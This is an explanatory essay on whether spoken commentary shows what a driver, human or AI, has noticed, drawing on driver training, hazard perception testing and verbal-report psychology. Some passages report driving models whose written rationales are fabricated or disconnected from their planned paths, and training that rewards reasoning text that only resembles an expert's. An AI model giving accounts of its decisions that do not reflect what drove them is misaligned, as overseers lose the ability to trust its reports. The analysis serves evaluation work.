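# Can spoken commentary show what an AI driver is aware of?

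## What a running commentary is and what it would have to show

A running commentary is an account, given during a drive, of what the driver sees, expects and intends. People have given such commentaries in police and advanced driver training for decades. Some self-driving systems now generate them too, and developers offer them as a way to check what the system has taken in. For example, a car approaching a crossing might display "slowing for the pedestrian" on its dashboard and then slow down. A passenger would naturally conclude that the system has detected the pedestrian and is braking for that reason.

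That may well be right. But the passenger would see exactly the same thing if the car were slowing for a queue of traffic beyond the crossing, and the part of the system that generates text had produced the sentence that usually goes with slowing near a crossing. A single match between a sentence and a manoeuvre is consistent with several explanations. What would have to be true for the sentence to count as evidence of what the system is aware of? Driving instructors and examiners have faced a version of this problem with human drivers for much longer.

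### Commentary driving

Commentary driving is the practice, used in training and examining drivers, of giving a running commentary at the wheel. According to *Commentary driver training* (Young, Crundall and Chapman, 2017), drivers usually describe what they are doing (changing gear), what they can see (a pedestrian by the road), what might happen (the pedestrian may walk out) and what they intend to do about it (slow down, or move further out). *Roadcraft* (Home Office, 1974), the British police drivers' manual, similarly tells drivers to base their plans on what they can see, what they cannot see and what they may reasonably expect to develop.

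Helman (2008), in *Situational judgement in driver training and assessment*, reviewed commentary driving for the agency that then ran Britain's driving tests, and interviewed two police driving instructors about it. Police trainees start commentary in the second week of the four-week standard course, not in basic training, and practise it for about 40 minutes a day for two weeks. They train three to a car, so each also hears two colleagues attempt it. Instructors add topics in stages, starting with the start-up procedure and the weather, then the direction of the road, then junctions, and so on. Some forces have trainees scan in the order far, medium, near. The instructors also tell trainees that the commentary is meant to help the instructor understand what the trainee is thinking. Most of the eleven trainees who answered a questionnaire said they had difficulty deciding what to include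 and what to leave out.

Some driving examiners take a candidate's commentary into account. Under the *Advanced Car Test Guidelines* (2016) of RoSPA, a British safety charity, candidates may have to describe what they see, how they assess it and what they plan to do, though they can answer the examiner's questions instead if they prefer. Farnworth, in *Driving Tips from the St. Helens Group*, gives similar advice for the test run by IAM RoadSmart, another British organisation, where "spoken thought" is optional for an ordinary pass and compulsory for the top grade. Farnworth considers "Up ahead I see parked cars on the left" a poor example. A good one adds that the driver is slowing a little to leave room for opening doors and is watching for people walking out between the cars. Farnworth also thinks that good spoken thought could help a borderline candidate pass, in which case the examiner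 is treating the commentary as evidence about the driving.

According to the motoring website How a Car Works, the advanced test once included a five-minute commentary, but the organisers dropped it because people new to the technique could not always show their full ability. New Zealand includes spoken hazard reports in its ordinary licensing. The *Full licence test guide (class 1)* sets eight driving tasks, and in each the applicant must name the hazards and their response to them in a few simple words. On 25 January 2027, this part of the examination will move to the earlier, restricted licence test, according to NZTA's *Driver licensing system changes*.

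Instructors and examiners sometimes ask for the account after the event, which Helman calls delayed commentary. The driver doesn't have to talk while steering, but the account then depends on memory.

### Driving models that produce words

A driving model is a neural network that turns camera images and vehicle data into a planned path. A vision-language-action model is a driving model that also produces words. Wayve's LINGO-1 was an early driving commentary system. According to *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 writes out its reasoning and then a path for the next 6.4 seconds. A model's rationale is its written reason for a manoeuvre. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts interpretability among the clear advantages of such systems, but the evidence is weaker than that wording suggests. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in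 Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) points out that existing driving evaluations do not directly test whether the content of the reasoning explains the path. *Commit2Drive* (2026) cites several audits in which the reasoning often had little basis in the scene or was only weakly connected to the path.

The usual definition of commentary driving, given by Helman, is putting into words "at least some of the driving-related contents of awareness". This is a fair starting assumption for a person, since somebody who remarks on a cyclist has normally seen one. Applied to a driving model, the definition assumes the awareness that is in dispute, because a network can produce fluent and suitable commentary just by learning which sentences tend to accompany which manoeuvres. It is therefore best to use "running commentary" to mean only the words, and to leave open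 where they came from.

### Three levels of awareness

What is the awareness that the words are supposed to reveal? The standard account is that of the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. Situation awareness, on this account, has three levels: perceiving what is in the scene, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. Helman illustrates them with a lorry parked beside a pedestrian crossing. A driver who perceives the lorry has reached the first level. A driver who understands that the lorry blocks the view of the crossing has reached the second, and one who predicts that somebody might emerge from behind it has reached the third. (Writers on AI safety also use "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge that it is a model under test, which is a different sense from this one.)

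A commentary can stop at any of the three levels. "Lorry on the left" is perception. Adding "can't see the crossing" brings in comprehension, and adding "someone could step out" brings in projection, which is Endsley's word for prediction. The dashboard display's "Slowing for the pedestrian" names an object and implies that it matters to the car's path, but doesn't include where the pedestrian is likely to go. Even taken at face value, it covers only the first two levels.

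In *NARRATE*, Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected explanations of 2,050 driving events from 35 experienced drivers and instructors in Brisbane, some given during the drive and some afterwards over video. Annotators marked which of Endsley's three levels each explanation expressed. Among explanations given in the car, 89.0% expressed perception, 93.6% comprehension and 69.1% projection, and 59.1% expressed all three. Drivers may still have looked ahead in the 31% of cases where they didn't express projection. For example, a driver who brakes early for an amber light and says only "light's changing" has very probably anticipated the red.

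The levels are also hard to identify from the wording alone. Three annotators independently labelled the same 303 instances using the same guidelines. Two of them found projection in 71.9% and 59.7% of the explanations, and the third found it in 13.2%. Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues attributed this to a systematically different reading of what projection is, and settled that level by consensus between the two annotators who broadly agreed. So people can disagree about how much awareness a commentary expresses, even before they ask whether it accurately reflects the driver's awareness.

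"Noticed" has to mean less for a driving model than it does for a person. It means that the network's internal activity carries information about the pedestrian, and that this information came from the cameras. Whether the network experiences the pedestrian is a separate question, and the argument doesn't depend on the answer.

### Validity and the four conditions

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular inference from a measure, so the same measure can support one inference well and another badly. A viewer could draw at least three inferences from the display: that the system noticed the pedestrian, that the car slowed because of the pedestrian, and that it will slow for the next pedestrian. A commentary might be good evidence for the first inference and almost no evidence for the third.

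The inference from words to awareness, when somebody wants to use it to judge driving, needs four things to hold:

1. The words report what the driver noticed.
2. Producing the words does not change the driving.
3. What the words report affects the driving.
4. Training for better words does not break any of the conditions above.

A running commentary should report what the driver noticed. It fails to do so if the driver leaves out things they noticed or mentions things they didn't. It can also fail through bad timing. A trainer writing for Police1, an American policing website, observes that overloaded trainees end up "talking historically", meaning that their commentary lags behind what is happening on the road. For driving models, the corresponding property is grounding, the degree to which the words depend on what the cameras show.

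The requirement that speech not change the driving is familiar from research on awareness. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley examined a technique that interrupts a simulation to question the operator, and asked whether the answers were valid and whether the interruptions disrupted the task. The interruptions did not appear to do so. Commentary is a harder case because the driver talks throughout. Talking could make the driving worse because the driver is doing two things at once, an effect called a dual-task cost. It could also make the driving better, which is discussed less often but would undermine the inference just as much. Farnworth recommends spoken thought because it focuses the mind. If it does, the examiner is observing a driver who is more focused than they would be in silence. The same problem arises if a developer tests a driving model with its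 text output on, then ships it with the text off to save computing time.

What the words report must also affect the driving. In a driving model, coupling is the degree to which the planned path depends on the meaning of the words. Coupling is closely related to faithfulness. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the process behind the decision, and *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) describes a "faithfulness gap" between a model's rationale and what determined its motion. Coupling is needed to tell whether a pedestrian is safe, though not to tell whether the system detected them.

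Training is the condition most easily overlooked, because better commentary looks like progress. Drive's *coaching for the full licence test*, the official advice for people coaching New Zealand learners, says that new drivers need to understand what counts as a hazard in the test and what type of response the testing officer is looking for. It advises coaches to correct a missed or misdescribed hazard at once and to check that the learner is scanning all around the car. This is sensible teaching, but a learner can respond to correction by looking harder or by picking up the expected phrases, and the two may sound alike from the passenger seat. Developers of driving models have a similar choice of what to reward. One of the baselines in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) rewards a planner when a second model judges that its reasoning matches an expert's. This reward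 favours text that resembles good reasoning but does not by itself require the planner's path to follow from that text.

### Omission, fabrication and disconnection

When the inference breaks down, it does so in one of three ways, or in a combination of them.

An omission is something noticed but not said. Helman imagines a learner who approaches the crossing with the parked lorry, glimpses a pedestrian's legs underneath it, and slows. Later the instructor asks what it was about the lorry that made the learner slow down. The learner truthfully answers "Nothing", because the reason was the pedestrian's legs. If the instructor asks nothing further, they will record a lack of awareness in a learner who noticed more than most people would have. Helman therefore warns against assuming that a learner missed something merely because the learner did not mention it.

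A fabrication is a comment about something the speaker has not noticed. A second learner, who has practised the line "watching for pedestrians behind the lorry" and recites it at every parked lorry, might say it while looking at the satnav. The learner need not intend to deceive. A driving model would fail in the same way if it displayed "slowing for the pedestrian" at an empty crossing because sentences about pedestrians so often went with crossings in its training data.

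In a disconnection, the driver says something but does not act on it. Helman also describes a driver like this, who knows that the lorry may be hiding somebody but passes it at normal speed, trusting to quick reactions. What this driver says about the road is correct, and the awareness is real, but it has no effect on the speed. *Seeing Is Not Steering* reports a similar pattern in Alpamayo-R1, an earlier model in the Alpamayo family. Small changes to the camera image could alter the model's actions, in some cases enough to cause a collision, while its rationales stayed the same.

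A real case can combine these categories. In another of Helman's examples, a driver moves towards the centre of the road to see around a left-hand bend, never mentions the bend, and later explains the move as a way of keeping clear of parked vehicles. Leaving out the bend is an omission. The explanation alone doesn't show whether citing the parked vehicles is a disconnection or a fabrication. It is a disconnection if the driver saw them at the time but they played no part in the steering, and a fabrication if the driver noticed them only afterwards.

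A passenger can sometimes catch a disconnection without help, when the driver says one thing and the car does another. Omissions and fabrications are harder to catch. A driver who doesn't mention a pedestrian may have missed the pedestrian or may have seen them and kept quiet, and a practised phrase sounds the same whether or not the driver looked. Telling these cases apart requires a criterion, meaning an independent measure of awareness to compare with the commentary. For human drivers, an established candidate is the hazard perception test, which scores how early and accurately a person responds to developing dangers in traffic videos.

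## How hazard perception tests measure what a driver has noticed

Since November 2002, learner drivers in Britain have had to pass a hazard perception test before they can take the practical driving test. Candidates watch short videos that show the road from the driver's seat, and press a button as soon as they spot a developing hazard, an event that will require the driver to slow down or steer away. Candidates don't have to say anything, so their scores don't depend on how well they can describe a scene or whether they have memorised phrases such as "watching for pedestrians behind the lorry". This makes the test an attractive standard for checking commentary.

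Hazard perception is somewhat narrower than situation awareness in driving, though Helman regards the two as essentially the same. Drivers are aware of many things that never become hazards, such as the speed limit or a car following at a safe distance, and the test doesn't score whether they noticed these. But it measures almost directly whether a driver noticed a hazard such as a pedestrian.

### From a button press to a score

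The scoring depends heavily on the choice of clip. *The development of hazard perception testing* (Grayson and Sexton, 2002) describes how TRL, Britain's Transport Research Laboratory, chose clips for the national test. The researchers wanted hazards that develop and that an experienced driver could see coming by scanning the road. They also wanted little clutter beforehand, so that it was clear what a viewer was responding to. The test had to measure more than reaction time, because reactions slow with age while anticipation should improve with experience. A test of pure reaction speed would therefore tend to favour younger drivers over more experienced ones.

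The researchers then set a scoring window for each clip. It runs from hazard onset, the earliest point at which a viewer could respond to the hazard, to hazard offset, the point at which the hazard has become obvious. In one TRL clip, a cyclist comes out of a side road, disappears behind a van and re-emerges in the path of an oncoming vehicle. TRL plotted when 444 trial participants had pressed the key, found a cluster of responses about 26 seconds into the clip, and checked the video to confirm that the cyclist was the cause. TRL based the start of the window on when the cyclist first came into view, and its length on the spread of the responses.

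The scoring method came from earlier tests by the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER), whose windows lasted from one to seven seconds. NFER divided each window into five equal bands. A first press in the earliest band earns five points, a first press in the latest earns one, and anything outside the window earns nothing. The bands keep the hazards comparable. If the scorers added up response times instead, a hazard that took seven seconds to develop would count for far more than one that took a second.

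A candidate could still cheat by pressing constantly. NFER therefore gave zero to anyone who pressed more than eight times in a clip with one hazard, or more than fifteen times in a clip with several. *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips* (Helman, Weekley and Marino, 2025) reports that software in the current test checks for patterns of frequent pressing and can disqualify the candidate.

Suppose a clip shows a lorry parked beside a pedestrian crossing. A pedestrian's legs become visible under the lorry at 20.0 seconds, and the pedestrian steps out at 25.0 seconds. The window is five seconds long and each band lasts one second. The table gives invented results for five viewers under NFER's rules. Its last column uses the finer scale from the 2025 validation, which is the percentage of the window remaining when the viewer first presses within it.

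| Viewer | Presses (seconds into the clip) | Points | Window remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21.4 | 4 | 72% |
| B | 24.5 | 1 | 10% |
| C | 19.6 | 0 | 0% |
| D | 19.6 and 20.8 | 5 | 84% |
| E | Every two seconds, twelve times in all | 0 (too many presses) | – |

Viewer C may well be the best driver of the five. C may have pressed on realising that a lorry beside the crossing could hide somebody, before anyone was visible, but gets the same score as a viewer who never pressed. Ventsislavova and Crundall raise this problem in *The hazard prediction test*, and add that researchers have no clear guidelines for deciding where onset and offset fall. They also point out that a press inside the window may be a response to something else. Viewer A, for example, might have pressed at 21.4 seconds because of a cyclist on the other side of the road. The button records when a viewer responded but not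 to what, so a press can confirm a comment about the pedestrian only if the clip contains nothing else worth pressing for. TRL could arrange that in its clips, but it is rare on ordinary streets.

### Asking what happens next

Hazard prediction tests don't time responses, so they don't need a scoring window. The video cuts to black just as the hazard begins to develop, and the viewer has to predict what happens next. Ventsislavova and Crundall compared two ways of collecting viewers' answers.

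In a free-response hazard prediction test, 61 university students and staff watched 15 clips and were asked to type what was about to happen, including what the hazard was, where it was and how the situation would develop. Two raters marked each answer right or wrong. Drivers with at least a year's experience since passing their test got 54.9% right, against 45.6% for a less experienced group that included learners. Where the clip ended made a much bigger difference than experience. Participants were right 72.3% of the time when it ran into the first few frames of the hazard, 50.7% when it was cut about 0.6 seconds earlier, and 28.6% when it was cut about 1.2 seconds earlier. A prediction score therefore depends as much on where the tester cut the clip as on the driver, and is only useful for comparing people who saw the same cut.

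In the multiple-choice version, 51 people picked one of four options. The wrong options were the most common mistakes from the first experiment. Learners scored 71.7%, novices 79.3%, and two groups of more experienced drivers about 89%. Guessing would produce 25%, so these figures are not directly comparable with the free-response ones. Ventsislavova and Crundall also matched 20 people from each experiment for driving experience and found no sign that one format separated novices from experienced drivers better than the other. With ten people in each group, they could have detected only a large difference.

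Multiple-choice answers are quicker to mark than typed predictions, and safer for checking a commentary. A typed prediction is itself a short commentary, so someone who is bad at describing traffic would do badly on both, and the two measures would agree even if that person had noticed the hazard. The weakness of multiple choice is that a viewer who missed a pedestrian beside a parked lorry may still choose "a pedestrian steps out" because it sounds plausible.

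The black screen also matters, because it stops novices from searching the last frame for a clue they missed while the clip was playing. Ventsislavova and Crundall cite an earlier experiment by Jackson and colleagues in which the test separated the driver groups when the screen went black but not when the last frame stayed on display.

### SAGAT and SPAM

Researchers who study pilots and air traffic controllers also interrupt people to find out what they know, but they ask about the whole situation, not just one hazard. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley tested, the experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks a set of questions. The experimenter might ask a driver where the nearest vehicle behind them is, whether it is gaining on them, and whether they will have to stop at the junction. The experimenter then marks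 the answers against the simulator's record of the scene.

The questions can cover perception, comprehension and projection separately. They also solve much of the omission problem, because a driver who would never bother to mention the car behind has to say whether there was one. But the answers rely on memory, so a driver who noticed the car and forgot it a few seconds later looks the same as one who never saw it.

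The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which came out of research on air traffic control, leaves the task running and the scene in view. The operator signals that they are ready for a question, and the experimenter records how long they take to answer it. The rationale is that awareness often consists in knowing where to look, so a driver who already knows that a motorcycle is coming up on the right will answer a question about it sooner than one who has to search the mirrors. But a question about the mirrors also reminds the driver to check them, so the method can create some of the awareness it is supposed to measure. Answering also takes some attention away from the road.

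SAGAT needs a simulator because it requires freezing the scene, which is impossible on a public road. An instructor in the passenger seat could in principle use SPAM on the road, but wouldn't have the simulator's complete record of what was there to notice.

### Experience, crashes and the meaning of a score

The quickest way to check whether drivers with higher hazard perception scores notice more is to compare groups who ought to differ. Helman, Weekley and Marino did this for the computer-generated clips that replaced the original British videos in 2015. They tested 105 drivers who had held a licence for at least ten years and 73 learners, 92% of whom had spent fewer than 20 hours on the road. Across 16 clips containing 18 hazards, the experienced drivers averaged 55.6 out of 100 and the learners 48.3, a statistically significant difference.

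Most of the gap arose because the learners responded later. On average, 86% of the experienced drivers and 84% of the learners pressed inside the window for a given hazard, so missed hazards can account for only about one of the seven points between the groups.

Learners unexpectedly scored higher than experienced drivers on two of the 18 hazards. On one, learners averaged 44.6 and experienced drivers 31.8. Helman and colleagues speculate that learners knew the scene's unusual combination of elements from their training materials. If so, a high score on that clip reflects revision for the test rather than skill in reading the road. The other hazard was an everyday event, and the researchers could not explain why learners did better on it.

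NFER found that a test that separates learners from experienced drivers may still fail to identify safe drivers. Three of its four tests separated the two groups. But when researchers followed up 1,092 drivers, about half of whom had taken one of the tests, scores predicted the near misses that drivers reported in their first year but did not significantly predict their accidents. TRL reanalysed the data with 24 statistical models of whole-test scores, and the hazard score made no significant contribution in any of them. The individual hazards that best separated experienced from inexperienced drivers tended, if anything, to be worse at separating accident-free drivers from the rest. Another study, by TRL and the University of Surrey, found no association between scores and accidents, although scores were related to drivers' speeds on the road and to expert judgements of their ability. Grayson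 and Sexton concluded that the test was "reliably measuring something", but apparently not something that predicted accidents. TRL then rebuilt the test around scanning and anticipation.

Helman and colleagues know of only two official hazard perception tests that anyone has independently validated against crashes, those of Great Britain and New South Wales. For the wider research, they point to systematic reviews from 2022 and 2023. The British evidence comes from a study that followed learners into their first years of driving. In *Cohort study of learner and novice drivers II*, Wells and Baughan planned to contact 8,000 driving test candidates every three months from November 2001 to May 2005, and to send questionnaires to those who passed at 6, 12, 24 and 36 months after they passed. Recruitment began before the hazard test was introduced and continued afterwards. According to the summary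 of the Department for Transport's *Cohort II*, the sample started with 42,851 learners, and more than 10,000 new drivers took part at six months and just under 2,000 at three years.

Wells and colleagues published the results in 2008, and *How can we produce safer new drivers?* (Helman, Grayson and Parkes, 2010) reproduces the crash estimates. These estimates cover accidents on public roads, excluding those at low speed. One can be 95% confident that the true reduction is at least as large as the figure in brackets.

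| Comparison | Reduction in all such accidents | Reduction where the driver accepted some blame |
|---|---|---|
| After the test's introduction, compared with before | 11.3% (0.3%) | 17.4% (3%) |
| Highest scorers, compared with lowest | 9.4% (0.9%) | 15.6% (4.5%) |

The best-known of these numbers is the 11.3%, which appears, for example, in *Hazard perception test wins road safety awards*, an announcement by DVSA, the agency that now runs Britain's driving tests. But it estimates the policy's effect. The new test gave learners a reason to train, and the training could have made them safer even if their scores had measured nothing. Comparing high and low scorers is a more direct way to check whether the score is valid, and that relationship looks real but modest. The accidents were self-reported, many drivers dropped out, and the Department for Transport warns that associations in the study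 are not necessarily causal. A difference of 9% or 16% between the highest and lowest scorers is useful for licensing, but it is much too small to establish whether a particular driver saw a particular pedestrian.

Other results are mixed. Ventsislavova and Crundall list five studies that failed to separate inexperienced or crash-involved drivers from safer ones. Petrova (2019), in *Development of a Cross-Cultural Hazard Perception Test*, found no difference between novice and experienced drivers in three British experiments on the design of the traditional test, or in a fourth that compared China, Spain and the United Kingdom. The difference appeared when Petrova switched to a prediction test, and it held up in the same three countries and later in Israel. (Petrova also publishes as Ventsislavova, so this is further work from the same group and not an independent replication.)

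The National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025) followed American teenagers from the start of their driver education, using their test results and electronic records of their driving. It found a link between hazard test performance and driving risk. Training raised the average score from 40% to 63%, and the teenagers still had the skills 65 days later.

### The threshold for responding

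The learners in the British validation responded to nearly as many hazards as the experienced drivers, but later. They may have noticed the hazards later, or they may have noticed them just as early and waited until the danger grew before responding.

In the invented lorry clip, suppose that every viewer's sense of danger rises steadily from 0 at 20.0 seconds to 10 at 25.0 seconds. A driver who presses when it reaches 3 presses at 21.5 seconds and scores four points. A driver who waits until it reaches 7 presses at 23.5 seconds and scores two. Their scores differ even though both noticed the same things at the same moments.

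Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, keeps these two possibilities apart. Sensitivity is how well somebody tells hazardous scenes from harmless ones. The response threshold is how much evidence of danger they need before they respond. (Psychologists usually call the threshold a "criterion", and a difference in it "criterion bias", which has nothing to do with a criterion for checking commentary.) Sensitivity, written d′, comes from two proportions:

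d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of hazardous scenes to which a driver responds, F is the share of harmless scenes to which they respond, and z converts each proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose one driver responds to 84% of hazardous scenes and 31% of harmless ones, while a more reluctant driver responds to 50% and 7%. Both have a d′ of about 1.5, so they are equally good at telling the scenes apart. A third driver who responds to 50% and 31% has a d′ of only 0.5. A test that scored only the hazardous scenes would give the second and third drivers the same mark. The British test comes close to this, because it awards points for responses to hazards and takes false alarms into account only when there are enough of them to look like cheating.

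Researchers have used a version of this analysis to study why novices respond late. They compared novice with experienced drivers, and trained with untrained drivers, on several video-based measures of hazard perception. They treated hazard as a matter of degree instead of classifying each scene as hazardous or not. A difference in threshold explained the results better than a difference in sensitivity did.

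This casts doubt on response times as a measure of noticing, but doesn't rule them out. The threshold in this account reflects a difference in awareness only if it is the amount of danger a novice needs before noticing that a scene is hazardous. It could instead be the amount they need before being willing to call the scene hazardous.

Later work suggests that sensitivity also plays a part. *What happens when drivers face hazards on the road?* reports on 143 learner, novice and experienced drivers, some of them traffic offenders, who took a multiple-choice perception and prediction test. Their d′ differed with experience, which a pure threshold account would not predict. Experienced drivers also do better on prediction tests, where viewers have to say what happens next and reluctance to press a button cannot explain the difference. Thresholds can also be higher in expert drivers, who, as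 Ventsislavova and Crundall note, may delay a response or not respond at all because they are confident of handling the situation. Novices are probably both somewhat worse at anticipating hazards and slower to treat them as hazards, in proportions that depend on the clips.

Commentary also depends on a driver's threshold for speaking. A driver who is reluctant to call anything a hazard may press the button late and say little, and an examiner might take the agreement between the two measures as confirmation that the driver had missed things. A prediction test or a direct question would be a better check on that driver than commentary, which depends on the same reluctance as the button.

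### What carries over to a driving model

The timing procedure works for a driving model much as it does for a person. A developer can play the model a clip, record when its text first mentions the pedestrian or when its planned path first changes, and compare those times with hazard onset and offset. Onset, such as the first frame in which the pedestrian's legs are visible, depends only on the video, so it is the same for a model and a person. A penalty for false alarms is even more important for a model, because one that produced "watching for pedestrians" at every frame would be scored as responding to every pedestrian sooner than any human driver.

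Thresholds are in one respect easier to study in a machine than in a person. If a model gives each possible hazard a numerical score, the developer can change the threshold, run the same clips again and count hits and false alarms at each setting. People can't repeat a clip in this way because they remember what happened.

The human norms for these tests do not carry over to AI models. The width of a scoring window depends partly on when people pressed, and NFER based its limit of eight presses on how often people press. More importantly, researchers interpret a high score as a sign of awareness because experienced drivers tend to score higher and high scorers crash somewhat less, and both findings are about human drivers. A score of 70 on the British clips would not show that a model matches a driver with ten years' experience, since the model might respond early to a pair of legs under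 a lorry but miss a fallen tree that any learner would notice. Hazard tests given to models therefore need their own validation against how those models later behave in traffic.

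## How much of what drivers notice reaches their words

Commentary can show that a driver noticed a cyclist only if the driver mentions it, whereas a hazard perception test can show this without the viewer saying anything. The value of commentary as evidence therefore depends on how much of what drivers notice they say, and how accurately they say it. Psychologists have argued over both for decades, though mostly about people solving puzzles or choosing goods in shops. The remarks "cyclist on the left" and "I slowed because of the cyclist" help to show where they disagree, and there is much better reason to trust the first.

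### "Cyclist on the left"

The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave the standard defence of verbal reports in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). On their theory, people can report whatever they are attending to, because short-term memory still holds it. Saying aloud a thought that is already in words, such as a phone number, takes almost no extra effort. Putting a sight or an image into words takes longer, but should not change the order of their thoughts. But explaining a thought, or reporting only certain kinds of thought, makes people attend to things they would otherwise have ignored, so the report no longer describes what they would have thought in silence.

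A driver who says "cyclist on the left" is putting a sight into words. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that the report will be accurate if the driver is attending to the cyclist while speaking, but not that it will be complete. They expected people to fall silent when a task became very demanding, and they did not think anyone could report something they had never attended to.

Later evidence mostly supports them. In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies (almost 3,500 participants) that compared people who reported their thoughts with people who worked in silence. On average, thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance, but asking people to describe or explain what they were doing changed their performance, usually for the better. All kinds of reporting tended to slow people down.

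This is good evidence that thinking aloud doesn't change the thinking much. It is little evidence that people voice everything they think, since somebody could solve a puzzle just as well while voicing half of their thoughts. The slowing also matters more on the road. Someone solving a puzzle can take longer, but a driver approaching a junction has a fixed amount of time, so they have to either give less of it to driving or say less.

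Commentary driving also differs somewhat from thinking aloud. Police trainees have to pick out hazards and rank them by importance, and New Zealand's candidates have to name the hazards and their own responses. On Ericsson and Simon's account, this kind of selection belongs with explanation, so the reassuring result for thinking aloud doesn't apply to it. A method that Hughes and Cole used in the 1980s is closer to thinking aloud. As Young and colleagues describe it, people say what they are looking at, without having to talk continuously or predict what will happen next.

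### "I slowed because of the cyclist"

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case against verbal reports in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings arranged in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the experimenters suggested it.

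According to Helman's summary, Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour using theories they already hold about what would plausibly cause it. To support this, they asked outsiders who had only heard a description of a situation what would influence somebody in it. The outsiders tended to name the same causes as the participants, so the participants' explanations, whether or not they were right, contained little that an outsider could not have guessed.

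The same is true of many explanations that drivers give. A passenger who sees the car slow down beside a cyclist will assume that the cyclist was the reason, and will usually be right. A driver who gives the same reason will usually be right too, but would be right just as often with no insight into why the car slowed. Sometimes the obvious reason is wrong and the driver gives it anyway, as when Helman's driver moved out for a bend and later cited the parked vehicles.

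Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that the experimenters could detect the influence of position only by comparing many shoppers, while each shopper had made a single choice and had nothing to compare it with. They thought researchers should ask when people can report the causes of their behaviour, since people probably can at least sometimes. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that experimenters had often asked their questions late, and about influences that participants might never have attended to. Ericsson and Simon's own theory also predicts that people will guess in those conditions.

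How the interviewer asks seems to matter as well. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated an experiment in which people choose between two photographs of faces, receive the wrong one by sleight of hand, and then explain why they chose it. Most participants didn't notice the swap, but about 80% did when an interviewer first took them carefully back through the moment of choosing.

The two camps disagree less about driving than their reputations suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they are currently sensing and what they plan to do, so they would have accepted a driver's report of "cyclist on the left". Their doubts apply to "I slowed because of the cyclist", which implies that the car would have kept its speed if the cyclist hadn't been there. The driver can't observe that any more than the passenger can. A driver who consciously thought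 "cyclist, ease off" can report the thought accurately, and it is reasonable evidence about the cause, but a driver who was already slowing down for the bend ahead could have had the same thought.

An explanation can still be useful evidence of noticing when it contains something that the passenger couldn't have guessed. If the driver says "I slowed because she looked over her shoulder", it remains uncertain why the car slowed, but the driver has almost certainly seen the cyclist look round. (Driving models also give false reasons, though they come by them differently.)

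### What busy drivers leave out

Hughes and Cole (1986) asked people to say what attracted their attention, either while driving a route or while watching a film of it. According to Helman, people watching the film made nearly 40% more remarks about traffic control devices, such as signs and signals, and 76% more about other vehicles than people driving the route.

The comparison can't establish that the 43% is the share of vehicles that drivers notice but don't mention. Drivers may have noticed fewer vehicles because they were busy driving, and viewers with nothing else to do may have looked at vehicles that no driver would need to look at. Helman suggests that driving took precedence and sometimes prevented people from speaking, which seems likely to explain at least part of the gap. Drivers have to keep track of nearby vehicles to avoid hitting them, so vehicles would probably be among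 the last things they stopped noticing, yet the gap was larger for vehicles than for signs.

Smith and Murdoch (1986) had a better standard of comparison, because an expert had already assessed the roads. Their students were learning to survey quiet rural roads in the United States, using commentary to identify stretches that gave drivers too little information. Some commented while driving and others while watching a video of the same route. The experimenter scored how well each student identified the problems, and the video group did better on average. Helman treats this as direct evidence that driving makes commentary worse. However, the students were looking for faults in the road, not immediate dangers, and a low score could again mean that a student either missed a fault or noticed it but didn't manage to mention it.

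Other experiments have used verbal tasks unrelated to the road. Bowdich and Groeger (2002) had people on a test track judge whether to drive through gaps between traffic cones. At the same time they did either a verbal reasoning task or a running-addition task with numbers they heard. Accuracy on the verbal tasks was between 7% and 11% lower than when people did them without driving, while the driving itself did not suffer. An examiner in the passenger seat would have seen a competent drive and had no sign, apart from the words, that the driver was short of capacity. (Speaking can harm driving too, and the effect on the words is additional to that.)

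Driving may interfere less with commentary than with reasoning or arithmetic, because commentary is about the scene that the driver has to watch anyway. A simulator study by Spence and Read (2003), in which drivers repeated a spoken message as they heard it, offers some support for this. Driving reduced their accuracy by 30% when the message came from the side but by only 11% when it came from in front. Helman takes this as tentative evidence that the two tasks interfere less when they draw attention in the same direction. But Hughes and Cole's participants still said much less while driving, even though they were talking about the road and whatever had caught their attention, which is about as undemanding as a commentary can be.

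### How much a silence should count

The omission rate is the share of noticed things that a driver doesn't mention. None of these studies measures it, because that would require an independent record of what the drivers noticed. But we can work out how much the rate matters.

Suppose that an examiner thinks there is a probability *m* that a learner has missed a certain cyclist, and then hears nothing about the cyclist. A learner who missed the cyclist has nothing to say. A learner who noticed the cyclist stays silent with probability *o*, the omission rate. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

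P(missed | silent) = m / (m + (1 − m) × o)

The table uses invented values.

| Situation | Chance of a miss before the silence | Omission rate | Chance of a miss after the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised speaker, quiet road | 10% | 5% | 69% |
| Ordinary learner, quiet road | 10% | 40% | 22% |
| Ordinary learner, busy junction | 30% | 80% | 35% |

When a learner who almost always mentions cyclists says nothing about one, the examiner has reason for concern. If an ordinary learner says nothing on a quiet road, the examiner can still be fairly confident that the learner saw the cyclist. The examiner learns almost nothing from silence at a busy junction, where they would most like to know what the learner saw, because the same demands make a learner more likely to miss a cyclist and less likely to mention one they have seen.

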